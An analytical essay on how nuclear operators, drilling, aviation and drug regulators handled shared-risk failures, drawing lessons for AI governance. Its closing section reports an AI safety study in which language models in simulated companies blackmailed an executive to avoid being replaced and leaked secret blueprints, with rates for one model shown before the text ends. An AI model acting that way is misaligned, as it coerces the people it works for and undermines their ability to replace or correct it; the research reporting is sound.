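In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Some radiation escaped, and damage to the plant, the clean-up and lawsuits cost billions of dollars. In December the companies that ran America's nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. They had much the same motive as the chemical makers after Bhopal, but INPO was far stricter than the body the chemical makers set up.

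### Why the operators organised

William Lee, INPO's first chairman, explained the decision to federal regulators in March 1980 (Nuclear Regulatory Commission transcript, *Progress, Status & Plans of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations*, 1980). Within weeks of the accident, Lee said, many in the industry saw that they needed a way to help each other focus on safety. Until then they had assumed that a plant was safe if it complied with the regulations.

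Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a history based on well over a hundred interviews, reports a remark that captures the operators' thinking: "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee." (A licensee is a company licensed to run a reactor.) Barnett and King credit the remark to INPO's founding chairman. Taylor and Wolak's *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (2012) cites the same page of Rees but credits Walter McCarthy, the head of Detroit Edison.

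The operators had good reason to worry. Barnett and King cite a 1983 study that found that the shares of electric utilities as a group lost value after the accident, and they note that by 2008 regulators had still not approved a new nuclear plant. Taylor and Wolak write that a country can close every nuclear plant after an accident because it can generate electricity in other ways. Banks may have had less reason to police one another because most people think the economy can't do without them.

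Operators' shared fate also gave them a reason to keep bad news quiet. After the accident, the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, and damaging evidence about both companies began to come out. The two sides then settled abruptly. Trout writes that other plant owners had pressed them to settle because they feared more bad publicity.

### Inspections, grades and premiums

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill studied INPO as a possible model for oil drilling. It reported that, as of 2010, INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A team of about 20 spent two weeks studying data from the site, two weeks at the plant, and a week or two writing and reviewing the report. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies for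 that one inspection. Those on loan could take what they learned back to their own plants. INPO also matched the industry's salaries, which helped it hire people as expert as the ones they inspected.

INPO graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president took the chief executives of the 26 operating companies into a private room and showed them every site's grade. A chief executive with a site graded 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 meant a shutdown, though INPO had not given a 5 since the late 1980s. At a larger dinner, INPO congratulated only the sites with the top grade. One chief executive said the process got "the whole top level of the utility industry focused on the poor performer". In the early years of Responsible Care, by contrast, only a consultant knew how each company was doing.

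The grades also affect what a company pays for insurance. Owners insure their plants against damage and lost power through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by its customers. NEIL's staff can look at the grades in INPO's office but can't take copies, and NEIL charges sites with better grades less. It also requires its customers to belong to INPO or show that they have equivalent oversight. By 2010 no company had tried the alternative, and the National Commission thought a company that left INPO would soon risk losing its cover. Federal rules require at least $1.06 billion of on-site insurance at each plant, and only NEIL sells it, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* (2025). INPO membership is therefore close to compulsory in practice, although the law doesn't require it.

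INPO has since replaced the two-yearly check with continuous monitoring, as its president, Robert Willard, explained in a conference session transcribed in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Shaping a Resilient and Innovative Future for Nuclear Safety* (2026).

In the system that the National Commission described, only chief executives and site managers saw the results. INPO passed useful lessons on to all plants but removed the site's name. This probably makes operators more willing to admit problems, but it prevents the public from checking INPO's work. Critical Mass, a project of the campaign group Public Citizen, compared INPO's secret reports with the regulator's public ones. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants*, Critical Mass found a range of problems that the regulator had apparently neither investigated nor made public. The Union of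 Concerned Scientists, another campaign group, has asked whether INPO can be impartial when the industry funds it.

### The regulator behind the institute

*Nuclear Regulation* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, notes that INPO has no legal authority over its members. But INPO can take its concerns to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and can close them.

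In December 1984 INPO inspectors began reporting serious problems at Peach Bottom, a Philadelphia Electric plant where some employees slept on the job. INPO sent letters and scheduled more inspections, but this peer pressure did not fix the plant or produce a response that satisfied INPO. The NRC then ordered the plant to shut down. When Philadelphia Electric submitted a plan for restarting it, an industry panel that INPO had convened condemned the plan, and in 1988 several top executives lost their jobs.

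Trout cites Gunningham and Rees's argument that the standing threat of tougher regulation keeps the nuclear system working. The National Commission describes two cases in which self-policing had no such threat behind it. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Its chairman ended the programme in 2008, after firms such as Bear Stearns had badly misjudged the housing market. Electric utilities fought off regulation of toxic coal ash and adopted a voluntary plan, and the Environmental Protection Agency stepped back. In 2008 a dam holding coal ash gave way in Tennessee and released more than a billion gallons.

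Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that the NRC now plans to inspect plants less. Its chair, Ho Nieh, justifies this by citing the industry's strong safety culture, and calls INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". But if operators obey INPO partly because they fear the NRC, inspecting plants less could weaken the self-policing that is supposed to make the change safe.

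### Paying for one another's accidents

American operators also share the cost of accidents. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the owner of each site must carry $500 million of insurance against harm to the public. If an accident does more damage than that, every reactor owner in the country pays a share of the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. The pool has 95 reactors, so it could raise about $15 billion.

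For example, an accident that caused $5 billion of harm would leave $4.5 billion to share, or about $47 million per reactor. A company with ten reactors would owe about $474 million, even if the accident happened at another company's plant. Owners can spread the cost over time, because the law limits payments to $24.7 million per reactor per year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). At that rate, paying out the whole pool would take more than six years. A further charge of up to 5% could follow, and beyond that Congress would decide what to do. Operators have never had to make these payments. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs for Three Mile Island, well within the $140 million of ordinary cover available at the time.

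The shared payments do little to reward care. An operator owes the same per reactor whatever its safety record, and the company that caused the accident pays no more into the pool than the others. An operator's main financial reason to avoid an accident is that it would lose its own reactor. Congress added the shared layer in 1975, but Trout points out that the operators created NEIL and INPO only after Three Mile Island. This is evidence that shared residual liability would not be enough to make AI developers police one another. NEIL's premiums probably do more for safety than the shared payments, because owners pay them every year and pay less if their grades are good.

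### What regulators required after the two accidents

The NRC imposed new duties on every plant after Three Mile Island. Its 1980 action plan aimed to reduce operator error through redesigned control rooms and more training. The agency also inspected plants more often and demanded more detailed reports of abnormal events. *Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) reports that the industry had 12 full-scale control-room simulators in 1979 and 71 by 1988. The NRC was more selective about shutdowns. In the late 1980s it kept several plants shut for years because it judged those particular plants unsafe.

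The Fukushima accident began in March 2011, when an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to a Japanese plant and its reactors overheated. A year later the NRC issued three orders. Two required all American plants to prepare for a long loss of power and cooling, and to install better water gauges in the pools that hold used fuel. The third required more reliable vents, but only in boiling-water reactors with containment buildings similar to those at Fukushima. Each order thus covered the plants that might share the weakness it addressed. The NRC let American reactors keep running while their owners did the work.

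After Fukushima, Japan took a much harder line, shutting down nearly all its reactors, most of them for years. Germany went further and abandoned nuclear power, closing its last reactors in 2023. Japan had the better technical reason for a broad response, since its other plants also faced earthquakes and had the same regulators. German plants did not face a comparable tsunami risk, so Fukushima revealed less about them, although it showed that engineers in a rich country could badly underestimate a rare hazard.

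### Did INPO make plants safer?

American nuclear plants have become more reliable. A presentation at CSIS, a Washington research institute, compared typical plants in the 1980s with those about 30 years after INPO's founding. Output rose from 63% of the maximum possible to 91%, automatic emergency shutdowns fell from seven a year per plant to none, and radiation exposure fell to a sixth of its earlier level.

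David and colleagues looked more closely at unplanned outages, most of which begin with an emergency shutdown. These shutdowns put great stress on equipment, which makes a serious accident more likely. The study covered 5,349 periods of operation at 47 plants between 1976 and 1991. The average period lasted 26 days before 1980 and 53 days from 1986. After allowing for other influences, such as how recently a plant had refuelled, David and colleagues found that most of the fall in risk came after 1985, mainly at the plants that had been worst before the accident. Most of the others showed no significant improvement.

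This is roughly what we would expect if INPO worked, since its methods put pressure on poor performers and its influence grew in the late 1980s. But the NRC was shutting down bad plants in the same years, and David and colleagues say the NRC led the safety effort. Plants with unusually bad records also tend to move back towards the average anyway.

Researchers could compare members of Responsible Care with non-members to help judge its effect. They could not do this for INPO, because every company operating or building a nuclear plant had joined by the end of 1980. Operators also had other reasons to improve. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby group, credits the companies' safety culture and the NRC as well as INPO for the improvement in *The Nexus Between Safety and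 Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020).

The absence of another meltdown in the United States is weaker evidence of safety than it might seem. American reactors have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years since 1979. If each had a one in 1,500 chance of a meltdown every year, the chance of seeing none in that time would be about 5%. At that rate, today's fleet would average one meltdown about every 16 years. The record therefore cannot rule out a risk that most people would find unacceptable.

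INPO probably helped, given detailed accounts of how it forced change at plants like Peach Bottom, but nobody has shown how much of the improvement would have happened without it.

### What AI developers have in common with nuclear operators

Frontier AI has fewer leading companies than the 26 that ran American reactors in 2010, so their chief executives could easily meet in one room. The companies also have a shared reputation to protect. Trout thinks an AI accident on the scale of Three Mile Island could set the whole industry back for a generation.

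Frontier AI developers differ most from nuclear operators in how they compete. When INPO began, regulators set the revenues of most electricity companies, so an operator had little to gain by cutting corners, and a safer neighbour was no threat. Frontier developers compete for customers and investors. Mark, who has proposed a self-regulatory body for AI, points out that Anthropic dropped a safety commitment in 2026 because it saw little sense in making one alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

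Competition would also make INPO's inspections hard to copy. Nuclear engineers can inspect one another's plants because the industry uses a small number of well-known designs and has few secrets. The National Commission expected trade secrets to be an obstacle even in oil drilling. An engineer on loan from one AI developer to inspect another would see what the rival most wanted to hide. A body with its own permanent staff could avoid this, but it would have to compete with the developers to hire them.

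The United States also has no equivalent of the NRC for AI. Taylor and Wolak put the NRC's staff at about 4,000 and its annual budget at $1 billion. If an AI institute found problems like Peach Bottom's at a developer, it would have no agency to turn to that could stop the developer from operating.

Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists the shared crisis that led to its founding among the reasons it succeeded, along with Lee's strong leadership and an ultimatum that made membership mandatory. AI developers have not had a comparable crisis.

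A shared fate means less to newcomers to the nuclear industry than to established operators, because the newcomers have no running plants to lose. Most of the firms exploring new reactors have never built one, and several came out of Silicon Valley. Of nine companies in a government pilot programme for new reactors, only one had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers by April 2026, Camacho reports. An adviser to one startup, Aalo Atomics, said it was "too early" to commit, though others expect to join. A small AI company with little revenue might also care less about a shared fate.

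### Proposals for an AI equivalent

*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws lessons from nuclear power and aviation for AI industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, which most leading developers have joined. It argues that voluntary safety work can make good use of the companies' expertise. Trout agrees that the Forum could be the start of something like INPO but thinks it has a very long way to go.

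He doesn't expect developers to form a mutual insurer like NEIL by themselves, so he wants the government to require them to insure against catastrophes in a way that encourages them to do so. Developers would then have votes on the insurer's board, which would give them some say in one another's conduct. The government's approval would protect their cooperation on safety from antitrust law. The legal duty to insure would substitute for the crisis that developers haven't had. The insurer would still have to set premiums for disasters that have never happened, whereas NEIL could learn from decades of plant inspections.

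Kierans and colleagues call nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI for liability. Critics object that nuclear weapons involve central control, physical limits and distinct catastrophic events, none of which apply to AI. Kierans and colleagues reply that they are comparing AI with power stations, not weapons. However, part of the objection also applies to power stations. Emergency shutdowns are easy to count, and INPO can grade plants partly because everyone agrees on what a badly run reactor looks like. AI developers have no such agreed measure yet.

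Other proposals draw on financial regulation. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, reports that in July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a standards body modelled on FINRA, which is funded by American stockbrokers and regulates them under government supervision. Mark makes a similar proposal in Lawfare, a legal publication. Each developer would have a seat on the board beside independent directors, and the body could require outside experts to attack a model before its release.

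FINRA's model suits AI better than INPO's in one respect, because brokers compete for customers and FINRA's rules bind them all. INPO has no such power and has never had to restrain companies in a race. But Taylor and Wolak judge that the nuclear industry has managed its risks better than finance has. They credit this partly to the fear that one disaster would ruin every operator and partly to regulated revenues, which leave little to gain from taking risks. AI developers don't have regulated revenues, and they may not fear a shared ruin if governments come to see them as too important to shut down.

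The supervisor would also need independence. Lawfare suggests building it around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests advanced models. The centre belongs to the Commerce Department, which traditionally promotes business, and the article concedes that any supervisor's attitude would change with the party in power. Congress gave the NRC the job of regulating reactors, while a different department promotes them.

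## Who was halted after failures in oil drilling, aviation and medicines

After Fukushima, American nuclear regulators applied each order to the plants that might share the weakness it addressed. Other American authorities have had to make the same judgement about oil rigs, airliners and painkillers. In 2010 they halted nearly every company drilling new deepwater wells, and in 2019 they grounded a single type of aircraft. In 2005 they put the same warning on a whole class of painkillers but asked for only one to be withdrawn.

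### The deepwater drilling moratorium

The Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico, exploded on 20 April 2010 and killed 11 workers. More than four million barrels of oil escaped. On 28 May Ken Salazar, the Secretary of the Interior, suspended the drilling of new deepwater wells, which his department defined as those in more than 500 feet of water, for six months. The order stopped 33 rigs. Wells already producing oil continued to operate.

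Companies that supply ships and shipyard services to the rigs sued. On 22 June 2010, Judge Martin Feldman of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana found that the government had probably acted arbitrarily, and he blocked the moratorium while the case continued (*Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar*). "Are all airplanes a danger because one was?" he asked. He accepted that the department's safety report supported new rules, but he found no reasoning that justified halting all the other rigs because one had failed.

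Several details counted against the government. The safety report discussed the dangers of drilling below 1,000 feet, but the order applied from 500. Most of the halted rigs had passed an inspection since the explosion. Officials had apparently not considered suspending rigs one at a time until each met the new rules. The report also implied that outside experts had endorsed the moratorium, but eight of them publicly disagreed with it. The draft they had reviewed proposed halting only exploratory wells deeper than 1,000 feet.

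An appeals court refused on 8 July to restore the moratorium, because no rig seemed about to resume drilling. Four days later Salazar (2010), in *Decision memorandum regarding the suspension of certain offshore permitting and drilling activities*, replaced it with a suspension until 30 November. The new suspension was based on a rig's equipment instead of the water depth, and applied to floating rigs and any rig with its *blowout preventer* on the seabed. A blowout preventer is a stack of valves and cutting blades meant to seal a well when the crew loses control of it, and the Deepwater Horizon's had failed.

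The new order stopped much the same rigs as the old one, since drillers generally need floating rigs in water deeper than about 500 feet. But Salazar now gave reasons to think the rigs shared a flaw. Only a few companies make blowout preventers, and they use many standard parts. New tests had also found unexpected faults in the preventers on the relief wells BP was drilling to stop the leak. These faults were evidence of a shared flaw, but they were found on BP's own wells and were relevant to other companies' rigs only because the same manufacturers supplied both.

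Salazar also explained why he gave the inspections little weight. Inspectors had found nothing wrong on 27 of the 29 rigs they visited after the explosion, but the Deepwater Horizon had passed its last inspections too. Inspectors had missed the flaw in that rig, so a clean inspection did not show that the others were safe.

Feldman and Salazar disagreed most about what to do while the cause was unknown. Feldman thought the government could not treat every rig as an imminent danger before it knew why one had failed. Salazar thought that not knowing the cause was itself a risk, because other companies might be doing whatever BP had done.

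His other two reasons applied even if rivals' rigs had no flaw. The industry had no reliable way to stop a deepwater blowout, and a congressional subcommittee had found five major oil companies no better prepared for a large spill than BP. The Macondo spill was also using up the equipment that any company would need for another one. BP had projected that it could skim 491,721 barrels of oil a day, but by early July it was averaging fewer than 900. A second spill would therefore have done more damage than usual. Under the decision rule in the robotaxi example, when the potential harm is greater, a smaller chance of a flaw is enough to justify a halt. One company's failure can therefore strengthen the case for halting its rivals even if they are no more likely to fail than before.

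The law professor Holly Doremus (2010), in *Interior Hits the Pause Button Again*, thought the courts had been wrong about the first moratorium and that the second should survive a challenge anyway. David Guest, a lawyer for the environmental group Earthjustice, used the judge's comparison to defend the moratorium. He said in Earthjustice's *Court Lifts Moratorium, Green Lights More Deepwater Drilling in the Gulf* that if a 747 crashed, the government could reasonably ground the fleet until it knew why. His example supports a narrower order than the moratorium, however, because grounding every 747 would leave other airliners flying.

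### What the drilling halt cost and achieved

The government lifted the suspension in October 2010, several weeks early. By then BP had sealed the well, which freed equipment for other spills, and new rules covered well design and blowout preventers. The Department of the Interior's *Termination of the suspension of certain offshore permitting and drilling activities* required every company to show that it could get containment equipment promptly after a blowout. Each chief executive also had to certify that the company complied with the rules. Some companies called the new requirements a "de facto moratorium", according to *Moratorium, Jobs, and Oil Revenue*, a page hosted by IADC, the drilling contractors' trade association.

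The federal report *Estimating the Economic Effects of the Deepwater Drilling Moratorium* (2010) estimated a $1.8 billion fall in drilling companies' spending and a temporary loss of 8,000 to 12,000 jobs, including about 2,000 on the rigs. Joseph Mason, an economist at Louisiana State University, estimated 19,536 lost jobs and $5 billion in lost economic activity. The oil industry's lobby group publicised his figures in API's *New Study* (2010).

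Most of the gap comes from one assumption. The usual method of tracing lost spending through the economy would have given the federal economists a figure of about 20,000 lost jobs, but they took 40% to 60% of that because many companies had kept their staff. Knowledge Problem's *Estimating Job Losses Due to the Deepwater Drilling Moratorium*, a post on an economics blog, objects that the "good news" of a lower estimate came mainly from this assumption. But the early data favoured the lower figures. By mid-September only 820 people receiving unemployment benefit in Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas had blamed the moratorium, although that count leaves out self-employed people, who could not claim. BP set up a $100 million fund for rig workers in hardship, so the company responsible for the failure paid for some of the harm to workers on rigs that had not failed.

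Salazar argued that another blowout would cost far more than the pause. That comparison leaves out how likely another blowout was. Suppose one would have cost $40 billion, in line with the official inquiry's estimate that Macondo's losses ran to tens of billions. A $5 billion halt would then be worth its cost only if it cut the chance of a blowout by 12.5 percentage points, and a $1.8 billion halt only if it cut the chance by 4.5 points. Companies had drilled heavily in deep water for about a dozen years and had one such disaster in the Gulf, which suggests a chance of roughly 4% in any half-year. On those figures, stopping work for six months was hard to justify by itself, especially since the companies would still drill the postponed wells later. The pause makes more sense as time to prepare. Major oil companies committed $1 billion to a system for containing blowouts, which would limit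 the damage from any later accident, though they had begun organising that work before the second suspension.

Later inquiries partly supported the government's view that the problem went beyond BP. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling reported in January 2011 that mistakes by BP, Halliburton and Transocean were so systematic that they "place in doubt the safety culture of the entire industry". Halliburton had cemented the well, and Transocean owned the rig. William Reilly, who co-chaired the commission, argued in Oil Change International's *A Failure of Management* that the two contractors' failings were a problem for the whole system because both served the industry in virtually every ocean.

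This contradicts Yue and Ingram's description of the accident as unique to BP. It is strong evidence about companies that hired the same contractors but weaker evidence about other companies, because the commission was investigating one well. In December 2011 a panel of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, also told the whole industry to manage safety more systematically (Claims Journal, 2011). These findings justify common rules better than they justify stopping every rig. The commission noted that workers on rigs with no part in the spill lost their income because of the moratorium.

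### The 737 MAX and the same-type-design rule

American aviation law addresses the judge's question about airplanes. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can issue an *airworthiness directive*, a binding order to inspect, repair or limit the use of a product. Under eCFR's *Airworthiness Directives* (2002), it does so when it finds an unsafe condition in one product that is "likely to exist or develop in other products of the same type design". A type design consists of the approved drawings and specifications from which a manufacturer builds every example of a model.

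The rule applies regardless of who owns the aircraft, so an airline with a perfect record must comply if it flies the same model as an airline that had a crash. It also treats engines, propellers and onboard equipment as separate products, so a directive about an engine can affect aircraft from several manufacturers. Altering an aircraft does not exempt it, but its operator can ask the FAA to accept evidence that the change removed the danger. Anyone can also propose a different remedy that is acceptably safe.

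A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA told pilots how to respond to a similar emergency but let the aircraft keep flying. Another MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157. *Boeing 737 Max 8s grounded in US, Canada after crashes* (Miller and Gillies, 2019) reported that the FAA at first said it had no data showing the aircraft was unsafe, and grounded it only after about 40 other countries had barred it.

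The FAA's order of 13 March, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), was based on new evidence from the wreckage and refined satellite tracking, which together showed similarities between the two crashed flights and a possible shared cause. Both aircraft were 737-8s, but the FAA also grounded the 737-9 because the two models have nearly identical design features. Older 737s and other manufacturers' aircraft kept flying.

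This emergency order needed weaker evidence than a directive does. The possibility that the two crashes shared a cause was enough, whereas a directive requires the FAA to find an unsafe condition and judge it likely in other aircraft. The FAA met that standard after a 20-month review of the automated flight controls. It lifted the order on 18 November 2020, according to its *Rescission of Emergency Order of Prohibition* (2020), and replaced it with a directive that required repairs before any MAX flew again. Pilots also had to complete new training.

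The investigations supported grounding only one type of aircraft. The MAX had a new automatic system that pushed the nose down when a single sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, and this happened on both flights that crashed. Competing airliners did not have the system. The FAA chose the right aircraft but acted too late, allowing the MAX to fly for more than four months after the first crash. Two crashes of a new model in under five months were strong evidence of a design fault even before anyone had examined the second wreck, which may be why so many other regulators grounded the MAX before the FAA did.

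The crashes also exposed weaknesses in how the FAA approved aircraft. It had left Boeing's own employees to approve much of the design, and it did not fully understand how the new system worked. Other manufacturers went through the same approval process, so in December 2020 Congress passed a law that applied to the whole industry. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about systems that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew. The FAA must check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it lets the company approve a new critical system itself. In 2024 the FAA also required manufacturers to run formal programmes for finding and controlling safety risks. The grounding had covered only one model because no other model had the faulty system.

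### Vioxx and the other painkillers

Drug regulators had a harder comparison to make after the painkiller Vioxx failed. Its maker, Merck, withdrew it on 30 September 2004 because a trial had found it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Vioxx belonged to a large family, the non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs), which includes ibuprofen and naproxen. Within that family it was one of the newer COX-2 drugs, which companies had designed to cause less stomach bleeding. Pfizer sold two other COX-2 drugs, Celebrex and Bextra.

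The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to decide whether the danger came from Vioxx alone, from all COX-2 drugs or from all non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs. Two senior officials reviewed the trials in *Analysis and recommendations for Agency action regarding non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* (Jenkins and Seligman, 2005). In the table, a figure of 2 means that patients on the drug had heart attacks, strokes or deaths from heart disease at twice the rate of the comparison group. The FDA had not approved the COX-2 drugs lumiracoxib and etoricoxib.

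| Trial | Drug | Compared with | Relative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPROVe | Vioxx | Placebo | About 2 |
| VIGOR | Vioxx, high dose | Naproxen | About 2 |
| APC | Celebrex | Placebo | 2.5 at the lower dose, 3.4 at the higher |
| PreSAP | Celebrex | Placebo | 1.1 |
| CLASS | Celebrex | Ibuprofen and diclofenac | No difference |
| Two trials after heart surgery | Bextra | Placebo | About 2 |
| TARGET | Lumiracoxib | Naproxen | 1.44 (not significant) |
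| TARGET | Lumiracoxib | Ibuprofen | 0.79 (not significant) |
| EDGE | Etoricoxib | Diclofenac | 1.07 (not significant) |

The results for Celebrex conflicted, although the APC and PreSAP trials were nearly identical in design. Nobody had run a long trial of most of the older drugs against a placebo, so Jenkins and Seligman made the comparison indirectly. Several COX-2 drugs seemed to carry about the same risk as ibuprofen or diclofenac, and COX-2 drugs were riskier than a placebo in other trials, so at least some of the older drugs were probably riskier than a placebo too. The reasoning is sound, but each step adds uncertainty because the trials used different drugs, doses and patients.

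The older drugs had been on sale for years without an obvious problem, but Jenkins and Seligman gave that little weight. Heart attacks are common, so doctors who report suspected side effects are unlikely to notice a small increase. Only large studies had revealed the danger of the COX-2 drugs, and the older drugs had not gone through comparable ones.

Jenkins and Seligman concluded that the FDA should assume a *class effect*, a risk common to all the drugs in a family, until long trials showed otherwise. Aspirin was the one exception, because trials had clearly shown that it prevents heart attacks in some patients. The assumption also protected patients. If only COX-2 drugs had carried a warning, people might have switched to ibuprofen, believing it avoided the risk.

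On 7 April 2005 the FDA (2005) announced that every prescription NSAID would carry a *boxed warning*, the most prominent kind on a drug's label, about heart risks and stomach bleeding. Celebrex could stay on the market if Pfizer ran a long study of its safety. Non-prescription NSAIDs got milder label changes, because people take them in low doses for short periods.

The FDA asked Pfizer to withdraw Bextra because of its heart risk, reports of seven deaths from severe skin reactions, and the lack of any study showing an advantage over more than 20 alternatives. The heart risk alone would not have been enough, since the agency had no evidence that it was greater than that of other NSAIDs. Ketorolac, another NSAID with a serious warning, stayed on sale because it was the only one available by injection for pain.

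The FDA's advisers had voted 31 to 1 to keep Celebrex on the market and 17 to 13, with two abstentions, to keep Bextra. Ten of the voting members had recently consulted for the drugs' makers, according to a New York Times report cited in Managed Healthcare Executive's *FDA advisory committees recommend marketing COX-2 inhibitors, black box warning*. The agency followed the vote on Celebrex but overrode the one on Bextra.

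The process took just over six months from Merck's withdrawal, and later evidence mostly supported the warning. After a further review, the FDA strengthened it on 18 NSAIDs, according to *Stronger Warnings on 18 NSAIDs*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The long study that the FDA had asked Pfizer for ended in 2016 and found that, among about 24,000 arthritis patients, Celebrex at a moderate dose caused no more heart attacks and strokes than naproxen or ibuprofen. But a large pooled analysis of trials, published in 2013, found that high doses of COX-2 drugs and diclofenac raised the risk by about a third and that naproxen did not. The FDA was therefore right that the risk extended beyond the COX-2 drugs, but the drugs probably differed more than a shared warning implied.

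### Tests an authority could reuse

These decisions suggest several practical tests for how far a restriction should reach.

1. **Can officials name what the systems share?** An order should cover every company that has the suspect part, software or practice, and leave out those that don't. A blowout preventer is a better basis for an order than a depth of water.

2. **Who supplied or approved it?** A shared contractor can spread a fault between companies that otherwise work separately, as Reilly feared with Halliburton and Transocean. If the regulator's own approval process missed the fault, officials should also doubt the other products that went through it.

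3. **Would the inspection have caught the first failure?** If the system that failed had passed the same inspection, its rivals' passes mean little. Officials should recreate the conditions of the failure instead. For a robotaxi, they could cut its connection on a closed road and see what it does.

4. **How long will the restriction last?** As with the MAX, a lasting rule needs stronger evidence than a temporary halt. Officials should write down their reasons at the start, because a court may overturn even a sensible restriction if they can't explain its scope.

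5. **Would a second failure do more harm now?** If one accident has used up the emergency equipment or experts that everyone relies on, a temporary halt may be worthwhile even for companies with sound systems. It should end when those resources are free again.

6. **What will customers use instead?** Restricting one product does little good if people move to another with the same hidden fault. A common warning, or a quick test of the likely substitutes, may then protect them better than a ban on one company.

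7. **How can a company show that it is an exception?** Aircraft operators can offer the FAA another remedy, and drug makers knew that a large, long trial could clear their product. Salazar refused to let lower-risk drilling resume early because he did not yet know what evidence to ask for. Officials who impose a halt in that position should make finding out their first task, since careful companies will otherwise stay shut for as long as careless ones.

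## Experiments on whether AI systems fail alike and whether people assume they do

Developers of *language models*, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to write and carry out tasks, keep much of the models' design and training data secret. Outsiders therefore can't compare the designs the way the FAA could compare two aircraft models when it grounded the 737 MAX. Researchers can still give the same task to models from several developers and see whether they fail in the same way. Psychologists have also tested whether people assume that one AI's failure reveals something about the others.

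### Shared wrong answers

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option questions on a Stanford leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. On a second leaderboard, run by the AI company Hugging Face, pairs drawn from 349 models agreed on 42% of their shared errors. Chance agreement there would have been about 13%, since most questions had ten options.

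More accurate models made more similar mistakes. On the Stanford questions, when two models of average accuracy from different companies were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Kim and colleagues' estimates imply about 74% for two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average. Coming from the same company added only two points. On the Hugging Face questions, accuracy mattered less, while a shared developer added about seven points and a shared basic design about eight. Many models on that site are modified copies of a few free ones, which may explain the difference. The Stanford result is more worrying for regulators, because they most want to compare the strongest models from rival companies.

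The agreement rate counts only questions that both models missed, so it doesn't tell a regulator how likely a rival is to have a flaw once one company turns out to have it. An earlier study, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), comes closer to measuring this. It found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 of its models got wrong. If the models' errors had been independent, this would almost never have happened, even if every model had missed half the questions. But a hard question is hard for every model, so the result doesn't prove that the models share a defect.

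Some of the agreement also comes from flaws in the test. On seven questions, at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer, and in six of those the answer key was mistaken or more than one option was right. But such cases were rare, and most of the questions that every model got wrong had a single correct answer.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market to see what correlated errors would do. They had 20 models score 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions, and assumed that each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When 20 employers chose their models at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the employers' rankings had been unrelated, the figure would have been about 0.3%. Part of the gap is legitimate, because some applicants were unsuitable and good human recruiters would also have agreed about them.

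### Where the likeness comes from

Developers train their models on much of the same public text, including its mistakes. They also use similar methods, such as rewarding a model for answers that human raters prefer, so a weakness in a method can appear in every model trained that way. They may also buy training examples from the same suppliers. A faulty batch sold to three developers would be a common-cause flaw, as Halliburton's cement work could have been for oil companies.

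A developer can also train a model on another model's answers, a practice called *distillation*, which may pass on the first model's errors. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from Writer, a smaller company, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. They knew of no public link between the two. Whatever the reason for the match, officials relying on public documents would not have known that a flaw in one model was probably also in the other.

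Nobody has measured how much each of these sources contributes. Kim and colleagues could test the effect of a model's basic design only on the Hugging Face models, because companies rarely publish design details of their commercial models.

### Blackmail and leaks in simulated companies

Giving the same wrong answer in a quiz is very different from the kind of failure that would lead to a restriction. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic tested harmful behaviour directly in 16 models from seven developers, including its own Claude models. In the main scenario, each model ran the email account of a fictional company, with instructions to promote American interests. The emails revealed that an executive planned to replace the model that day with one that had opposite goals, and that he was having an affair. Anthropic wrote the scenario so that blackmail looked like the only way to stop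 him, and ran it 100 times on each model.

In a second version, the model had no assigned goal and its replacement would behave the same way, so the only pressure was the threat of being replaced. In a third, the model faced no threat of replacement, but a military contractor's new strategy conflicted with the model's goal, and a competitor asked the model for secret blueprints. The table shows the results for ten of the models.

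| Model (developer) | Blackmail, with goal conflict and replacement | Blackmail, with replacement only | Leaked blueprints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 96% | 86% | 57% |
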